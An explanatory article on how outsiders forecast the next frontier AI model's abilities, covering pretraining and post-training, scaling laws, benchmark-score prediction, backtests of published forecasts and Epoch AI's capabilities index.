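# Forecasting the next AI model from its predecessors and from insider information

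## What is being forecast, and what can outsiders know?

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models and replace them every few months, sometimes sooner. People outside these companies try to predict what each new model will be able to do before it is released. A business may want to know whether to build a product on the current model or wait for the next one. Governments and safety researchers want warning of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, early enough to prepare.

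Forecasters use the scores of earlier models, signs that the new model was developed from an old one, tests by people the company gave early access, and leaks. How useful this evidence is depends on what the company changed between models, so it helps to know how a model is made.

### From raw text to a product

The leading companies keep most of the details private. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models, which are far weaker but go through the same broad stages.

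Work starts with *pretraining*. The developer takes a neural network, in effect a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights, and feeds it text split into tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one). At each point the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that it was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. It was then trained on a much smaller dataset concentrated on mathematics, code and question-answering, a phase developers call midtraining, and finally on long documents. These three phases took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished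 model.

Two numbers describe this stage. *Training compute* is the count of arithmetic operations that the training takes, and it grows with both the size of the network and the amount of text. The counts are absurdly large. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of a run of 10^27 operations, which would keep an ordinary laptop busy for 30 million years. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of N tokens it is

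$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, in this case 2, which means that the model is as unsure as someone guessing between two equally likely options. Lower is better on both scales, and loss falls fairly regularly as compute grows, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws.

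Pretraining produces a *base model*, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Microsoft AI (2026) writes that the early stages of training its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, give the base broad knowledge and skill at prediction but leave open how the model should behave.

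*Post-training* covers everything after that. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the subject, divides it into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples and picks up the form of a good answer. In preference tuning, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR), a program scores the model's output by running its code against tests or comparing its final number with the answer key. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward r(o) that the model's outputs o receive, and the formula in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) is the same whether the reward comes from a second network trained to predict what people prefer or from a fixed rule. The source of the reward matters to a forecaster because a fixed rule can only score work that has a checkable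 answer. A long stretch of RLVR is therefore a reason to expect gains in mathematics and programming before gains in areas such as prose.

Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. A release is a checkpoint that the developer has picked, named, priced and equipped with safeguards. The *training lineage* of a released model is the chain of base models and training stages that it came through. "Chain" is a slight simplification, because a lineage can include merged models. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo base, the team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results, then averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-document phase.

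### One base, many names

Pretraining is the slow and expensive part, so developers have good reason to get several products out of each base. The Olmo team made three kinds of model from one base: Think, which reasons at length before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, an experiment that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base. After the first release, the team continued the large Think model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips and called the result Olmo 3.1. The extra training used roughly 12% as much chip time as the main pretraining phase.

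The scores changed even though the base model was the same. The model rose from 72.5% to 78.1% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong school students, and from 47.6% to 68.1% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. It fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval, which rates chat quality. One would expect roughly this pattern from more training against rules, with big gains on tests a program can mark and a loss on one it can't.

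The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar with more famous models. Its chat model V3 and its reasoning models R1-Zero and R1 all come from one base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Decoder reported that a later update raised R1's AIME 2025 score from 70% to 87.5% without changing the architecture. The updated model also used about 23,000 tokens per question, up from 12,000, so some of the gain probably came from longer thinking.

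Version numbers are a poor guide to any of this because they are product names. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5; Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted and goes to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that puts more computation into each answer. The label GPT-5.6 covers three models of different cost, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduces as Sol, Terra and Luna. Numbers can also be skipped. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.2 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. A higher number doesn't guarantee a bigger training run either. Earlier GPT generations had each grown about a hundredfold, but Transformer cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than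 its predecessor.

Even "a new base" is ambiguous. Midtraining alone raised the large Olmo base's average math score from 48.4 to 69.7, so a company that redid only the midtraining on an old pretrained checkpoint could fairly call the result either new or old. This ambiguity may explain conflicting accounts of GPT-5.5. The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads loss figures that OpenAI published later as showing that pretraining improved from GPT-5.3 onward. They could both be right if GPT-5.3 came from further training of an older base, but the loss figures can't show whether it did.

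### Four things to forecast

The narrowest target is a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. A forecast of 75% for a model that scores 78% is three points off. But the score depends on the test conditions, such as how long the model may reason, so the forecast has to name who runs the test and how. Scores also vary from run to run. Ettinger and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and only 0.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. A one-point error on GPQA is therefore within the normal variation between runs.

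Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a cycle in which models learn to ace a test, someone writes a harder one, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. Forecasting the next model's scores on those three is now easy but nearly useless, and the tests that will distinguish future models may not exist yet.

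Many people would rather know how capable the next model is overall. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A forecast of general capability is then a number on one of these scales, to be compared with the measured value. But the measured value is itself an estimate. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 on the ECI, and GPT-5.3 Codex, from two months later, at 156.2 with a range of 153.7 to 159.7. A forecast of no change and a forecast of a three-point rise would both fall within that range. Time horizons can be much less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran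 from 5 hours to 66. A forecast that falls within such a wide interval is very little evidence of the forecaster's skill.

Forecasts can also be about particular new abilities, such as whether the next model will be able to find an unknown flaw in a web browser and exploit it without help. Forecasters usually answer such yes-or-no questions with a probability. The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the ability appears and 0.64 if it doesn't. Defining the question is harder than calculating the score. Someone has to specify beforehand how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how much it can spend, or both sides will claim they were right.

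Forecasters have the least evidence about which abilities a new model will have. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that nobody could clearly predict which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Trends in one skill don't help much in predicting another. Second Thoughts gives an older example. In 2013, someone could have projected speech-recognition scores for 2015, but could not have used that curve to predict the rise in reading comprehension after 2016. A model can also have an ability before anyone elicits it. GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, but developers built on that only later, when they trained models specifically to reason. So when a model seems unable to do something, it may just be that nobody has yet trained or prompted it to.

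A release-date forecast can be checked against a calendar and its error measured in days, but only if the forecaster specifies which event counts as the release. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a limited group before general release, and at GPT-5.5's launch it held back access for outside software. Some models never come out. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts that in June 2024 Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for "later this year". By December, Anthropic had removed the phrase from its website and had not released the model. A forecast of that model's release date was therefore wrong, while a forecast of its benchmark scores could not be tested.

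### Who can check what

An invented example shows what forecasters can learn from each source of information. Suppose a company sells a model called Heron 2 and is about to release Heron 3. Only insiders know that Heron 3 is the Heron 2 base with three more months of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and that the company is also pretraining a new, much larger base for Heron 4.

Public release data are the easiest to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a page for software developers, lists the model's prices, its dated snapshot (April 23, 2026), the length of text it can take in and its knowledge cutoff (December 1, 2025), the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anyone with an account can confirm the price from what they are charged, rerun a benchmark, or test the cutoff with questions about recent events. Prices are also a clue to size, since larger models cost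 more to run. At the end of 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3 Opus and $4 for its small Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before Heron 3 is released, however, these data exist only for earlier models. If Heron 2 scored 64% on a programming benchmark, that score and its predecessors' scores give only a trend line. If Heron 3 is then released with the same price and cutoff as Heron 2 and a score of 78%, a shared base looks likely, but it is too late for a forecast to be useful.

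Developers also publish figures about themselves that outsiders can only partly check. Anyone can rerun a test on a released model to check its score, but outsiders can't check pretraining loss because measuring it requires the company's own checkpoints and test text. Loss is also hard to interpret. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* relays weaknesses that Pachocki himself listed, including that companies measure on different data and that reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. Suppose that Heron's maker publishes a chart in March with a new, much lower point marked "next base". The figure is accurate, but most readers will take it for Heron 3's loss and expect far too much of that model.

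Early access means permission to use or test a model before its general release. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners. METR tested GPT-5 before its release and, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. The public can check much less than a tester can. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that when Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores of unreleased models in 2026, it redacted much of the resulting report, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. Information the public doesn't see can change estimates of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement,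 AI that improves AI) notes that adding recent internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. In the Heron case, a tester who gets a checkpoint in April finds 75% on the programming benchmark and hardly any change elsewhere. No other source is as accurate before release, but the tester has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the checkpoint still has two weeks of training to go.

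Leaks and claims from unnamed sources are the hardest to check, because readers can verify neither the claim nor the person making it. After Claude 3.5 Opus failed to appear, Bloomberg cited it as one sign that large training runs were disappointing their makers. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the model had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI presented both accounts, but its readers could not test either one without access to the model. Suppose an employee of Heron's maker tells a reporter that the next model is enormous, meaning Heron 4, and the newspaper prints this as news about Heron 3. If Heron 3 comes out no larger than its predecessor, the story will look invented even though the employee told the truth.

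## How are a model's scores predicted from those of earlier models?

Forecasters predict a model's scores by extending curves fitted to earlier models. The oldest approach uses two curves, one relating training compute to pretraining loss and another relating loss to a benchmark score. Loss is easy to forecast, at least for the company training the model, but predicting a score from loss is much harder. A lot of recent work skips loss and forecasts scores from other scores.

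### From compute to loss

Each further increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. The usual formula is

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

where C is the training compute and L(C) is the loss at the end of a run that uses that much. The constant c is the *irreducible loss*, a floor that no amount of compute gets below, because some of what people write is unpredictable: no model can know which name will follow "My sister's name is". The constant a is the gap between the loss and the floor when C equals 1, and b sets how fast the gap closes. To use the formula, a developer trains several small models, measures their losses, finds the a, b and c that fit best, and then puts in the compute of the large model.

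In an invented example, runs of size 1, 10 and 100, measured in multiples of the smallest run's compute, end with losses of 2.000, 1.794 and 1.631. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.206 and the second by 0.163, about 0.79 times as much. Under the formula, the gain shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase, and 0.79 is roughly 10^-0.1, so b is 0.1. Subtracting all the remaining gains from the latest loss leaves a floor of 1.0, so c is 1 and a is also 1. For a run of size 1,000,000, ten thousand times larger than the largest of these, the forecast loss is 1 + 1,000,000^-0.1, or 1.251.

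Leaving out the floor, c, changes the prediction a lot. A power law without it, drawn through the last two points, gives a loss of 1.11 for the large run. With enough compute, it would give a loss of nearly zero, meaning a model that can predict the next word of any text. Small measurement errors also affect the prediction. If the middle run's loss had been 1.799 instead of 1.794, the fit with c would give about 1.19 for the large run, which is a good reason to train more than three small models.

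Outsiders can estimate C when a company publishes a model's number of weights and training tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so C is about 10^24 for the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. If the Allen Institute had used the same number of operations to train a smaller network on more text, the loss would have been different. The constants therefore hold only for one training recipe, and a forecaster who takes them from another company's models is guessing.

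### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The classic example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from the run. The report calls the forecast highly accurate and plots GPT-4 against the fitted curve, but it doesn't give the error as a number.

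OpenAI also forecast something closer to an ability, the *pass rate* on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. For this forecast the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the formula was

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where E_P means the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants to fit. Suppose that the average on the left is 2.0 for a small model and that k is 0.2. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the average by 1000^-0.2, about 0.25, and brings it down to 0.5. In terms of a typical pass rate (strictly, the geometric mean), the model has gone from about 14% to about 60%.

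The logarithm of a zero pass rate is minus infinity, so the formula works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before training ended. The forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI plotted, and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI did not forecast GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67% this way, because that score also covers the 15 hardest problems, which are the kind most useful to know about when forecasting new abilities.

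The report also describes a trend that reversed. Models had been getting worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 did better. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

An outsider couldn't have made any of these forecasts, because the method needs small models trained with the same recipe as the large one. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute, and OpenAI's charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

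### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that the way multiple-choice tests are marked removes most of the regularity in the relationship between a model's loss and its score. These tests seem like the easiest place to connect the two, because the base model doesn't have to write anything. A program reads the probability that the model gives to each option and takes the most probable one as its answer.

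Marking a multiple-choice question involves comparing the probability a model gives the right option with the probabilities it gives the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is marked right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it is marked wrong, even though its loss on the right answer is the same. So forecasting the score also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options, which ordinary scaling laws don't do.

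Schaeffer and colleagues measured the damage on five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion weights. For each question separately, they calculated how closely the result tracked training compute, and they did this at every stage of the marking. They began with the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Then they divided by the total probability of the available options:

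$$p_{\text{choices}}(\text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

After this one division, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

The noise doesn't necessarily average out over hundreds of questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so the ups and downs don't cancel exactly. Wrong options also tend to gain probability as models improve, presumably because a better model learns that the answer to a question about planets is a planet, which makes the wrong planets more probable too. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting every wrong option of every question separately. They found some regularity to build on, but for a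 given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Published scores don't include any of these probabilities, which would be a further problem for an outsider.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

A more basic worry about the step from loss to scores is that smaller models' scores may be no help in predicting abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues documented tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved abruptly. They called such abilities *emergent*.

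In a well-known 2023 reply, Schaeffer and two co-authors argued that the jump can come from how the answers are scored. For example, a calculation might take ten correct steps, with no credit for a partly correct answer. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes the calculation 3% of the time. At 80% per step it finishes 11% of the time, at 90% it finishes 35%, and at 95% it finishes 60%. Scoring only the final answer therefore shows almost no progress and then a leap, even though accuracy on single steps improves steadily.

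Another reply is that the charts had too few models. With five models spread over a huge range of sizes, a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, plotted dozens of open models on four of the tasks that Wei's group had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The scores followed smooth S-shaped curves. They could often forecast where the steep part would begin, using only models that scored slightly better than chance.

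The arithmetic result is a bit less impressive than it sounds. With the cutoff Ruan and colleagues usually used to separate weaker from stronger models, many of the weaker ones could already do the sums almost perfectly. The forecast would have been trivial, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value. Du and colleagues took a middle position in 2024, arguing that loss can be used to predict abilities, but only after it has dropped below a certain threshold.

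The scoring argument seems right, but it is of limited help to a forecaster, because a curve that is smooth in hindsight can still be very hard to extend. People who want a working program care about the final answer, since a program with nine correct steps out of ten doesn't work. To predict a leap in final-answer scores, a forecaster has to find the right quantity to measure in models that still fail almost every time. Smoother scoring isn't always enough to do this. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right option, but it recovered almost none of the lost regularity, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

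### Forecasting scores from other scores

Developers seldom publish the compute behind their best models, but nearly all publish benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues showed how much one can do with scores alone. They collected results for 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming and other skills. Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others, so the scores contain a lot of repetition. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, removes this repetition by finding the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then another that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

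The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a component for mathematical and coding problems and another for programming brought the total to about 97%. Three numbers per model therefore contain almost everything in the table. Writing S for those three numbers, the method rests on two relationships:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f \qquad\qquad y \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha)$$

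On the left, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but each family f has its own constants θ and ν, because some developers get more out of their compute than others. On the right, y is the score on a harder test, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^-t) is an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. Scores on most benchmarks follow this shape, rising slowly at first and again near the top. One extra unit inside the brackets raises a score from 50% to 73% where the curve is steepest, but only from 95% to 98% near the top.

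Only the left-hand relationship needs compute, so Ruan and colleagues could use the right-hand one to study GPT-4 without knowing anything about its training. They tested it on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to take actions over many rounds. They set aside the top tenth of models, which included GPT-4, and fitted the curve to the rest. The curve predicted GPT-4's results accurately, although the models used in the fit scored more than 10% lower. Programming skill had a large weight in both predictions. Unusually for this field, they also published the fitted formulas for several tasks in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The predictions matched those models' results well.

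This method doesn't quite forecast an unreleased model, though, because it needs the model's scores on ordinary tests to predict its scores on harder ones. In the invented case of Heron 3, a tester with a few early results could use it to estimate the rest, but everyone else would have to guess S.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got round this by using the release date, the simplest input available. They compared six ways of forecasting the scores of frontier models, meaning models that scored higher than every earlier one. Each method starts from either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. Some methods predict the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The others first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then use an S-shaped curve to predict the score from that measure. The capability measure is either the first principal component,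 which they call PC-1, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations do with games.

To choose among the six methods, they ran a *backtest*, making forecasts from earlier dates with only the data available then and comparing them with what happened next. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then forecast the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting every method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error over six benchmarks, in percentage points. This is a kind of average that gives more weight to large misses.

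| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date can predict frontier models' scores better than compute, even though it has no direct effect on a model, because it stands in for everything that improves over time, including algorithms and budgets. It works much less well for models in general, since companies release small, cheap models all the time. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, the date did worst, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for compute and 6.8 for PC-1. The exact order in the table is also not very reliable, because there are very few frontier models and some of the forecasts covered only two months.

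### What the forecasts for January 2026 got right

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used each model's release date and Elo rating, because nearly every frontier model had a rating. In February 2025, they forecast scores on three tests of agents. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from GitHub, and Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

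An agent's score depends on the *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's own simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The team therefore made two forecasts each for SWE-bench and Cybench, one for a simple scaffold and one for the best available.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the top scores at the end of 2025. The closest comparison for a simple scaffold is Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard that tests every model in a minimal agent with only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tied for the highest score among 2025 models on that leaderboard.

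| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Score reached by models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 76.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, best scaffold | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best scaffold on SWE-bench was 6 points too high, which is decent for a forecast made eleven months ahead. The others were all too low. The RE-Bench comparison is loose, because the 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and the forecast assumed little effort to get the best out of the model. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because their data came almost entirely from models that had improved through better pretraining, and OpenAI's o1 had just shown that training a model to reason at length could bring gains of a different kind.

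The most interesting miss is the one on simple scaffolds. The forecasts implied that a good scaffold would still add 33 points in January 2026, but it added fewer than 5. A likely explanation is that developers had begun to train models to plan, use tools and check their own work, so the models needed less help from outside software. The 22-point miss is approximate because the team's own agent had more tools than the Vals AI one but had to stop after 50 messages.

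The team also forecast when agents would reach certain scores. For 90% on SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffold, their best guess was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Codesota's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks published scores, lists 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, so that forecast did well. With a simple scaffold, they expected 90% in January 2028. Ten models on the Vals AI leaderboard had passed that score by September 2026, 16 months before the predicted date. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 97%, and Vals AI retired the test because it no longer separated the top models. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the team's best guess was December 2026, about a year after it actually happened. The true date fell within their interval of August 2025 to May 2033, but that interval spans almost eight years, so this says little about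 the forecast's accuracy.

### Newer methods

Two papers from 2026 address weaknesses of the earlier methods. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) object to deciding the shape of a score's curve in advance, because some scores rise steadily with training, some level off and some get worse, and no simple formula covers them all. They instead trained a small neural network to continue the curves, using 9,504 curves from 144 open pretraining runs scored on 66 tasks.

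The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run and forecasts the rest. Its input also includes how well the model predicts each of 256,000 words of text, whereas ordinary scaling laws use only the average loss. Models with the same average loss may be good at quite different things. For example, a model that gives two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same average loss as one that gives them 0.25 and 1, because loss depends on the product of the probabilities, which is 0.25 in both cases.

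The network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped (logistic) curves. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. About nine-tenths of the improvement in error came from learning the shapes of past curves, and the rest came from the word-by-word losses.

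Those are good results, but the tests covered only multiple-choice tasks and models with at most 12 billion weights. More importantly for outsiders, the method needs checkpoints from the first fifth of the training run. A developer has those and could use the forecast to stop a disappointing run early, but the public gets no checkpoints until the model is finished.

In the other paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) address the gap between base models and the products people use. They ask how high a score a developer can reach after post-training, given a certain amount of pretraining compute. To find out, they collected about 7,000 models, many of them different post-trained versions of the same base. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below, which they call the *capability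 boundary*. This score is close to the best result achieved but doesn't depend on a single outlier.

For a model pretrained with 10^24 operations, about as many as the larger Olmo 3 model used, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 70% on BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU knowledge exam), 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA.

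Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the boundaries hold over time. They split the models into four periods ending in March 2025, estimated the boundary in one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the clear exception, as newer models kept scoring above the boundary. A separate analysis allowed the boundary to change over time. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The 54% quoted above for 10^24 operations comes from a fit that doesn't account for time, and it already looks out of date compared with the 94%.

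This pattern makes sense if pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, while post-training can greatly improve its mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found further support for this in the base models, which were already near the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. A forecaster who knows only the pretraining compute can therefore predict the next model's general knowledge better than its mathematical skill.

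The test of whether boundaries last included new models only at amounts of compute that the older models had already covered. The 2-point figure therefore applies only to newer models within that range, and a company's next flagship may well use more compute than any model in the data.

### When training methods change

A backtest measures how large a forecasting method's errors would have been on past models. Those errors are a guide to the error on the next model only if that model improves for the same reasons as the earlier ones. Heron 3, for example, shares Heron 2's base, so its pretraining compute and loss are the same, and a forecast that runs from compute to loss to score would predict no improvement. Even if this method had predicted every earlier Heron's score perfectly, it would have missed the whole rise from 64% to 78% on the programming benchmark.

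A backtest can make a method look more accurate than it is. Pimpale and colleagues backtested their methods on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, looking at most a few months ahead, then forecast the performance of agents almost a year ahead. The chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest, but it missed by 16 points on Cybench and by about 22 on SWE-bench with a simple scaffold. The backtest did rule out some poor methods, such as predicting Elo from compute, but its 9.5-point error was not a reliable margin of error for the new forecasts.

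There is good evidence that the underlying trend changed at about that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of progress and finds that three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. In the same few months, developers increased their use of reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and used more computation for each answer. That makes it hard to say which change mattered most, and a method fitted to earlier models would have had no data on any of them.

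Forecasters can notice such a break once it has happened. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a new training recipe raises the scores possible with the same compute, too many new models will score above the old boundary, and the forecaster should then fit a new one. But this check requires a batch of new models, so it can't improve the forecasts for the first of them.

A change in training methods also won't necessarily affect every score. Epoch AI's fourth measure was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the whole period best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these. If so, a forecaster who had foreseen in 2024 that training would change soon would still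 have needed to know which skills the companies planned to train.

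## Did forecasts from public data anticipate the releases of 2025 and 2026?

Forecasts from public data mostly anticipated the ordinary releases but missed the size of the biggest jump. A straight line through earlier models' overall scores would have predicted the scores of OpenAI's releases in the winter of 2025–26 to within three points. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was four to seven months ahead of schedule on several measures. Progress in the following months was also faster than most forecasters expected.

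### Two scales for overall capability

The ECI puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI borrowed the idea from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score, between 0 and 1, that model m should get on benchmark b:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

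C_m is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

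The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with an ECI. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so a forecaster can compare the index with either.

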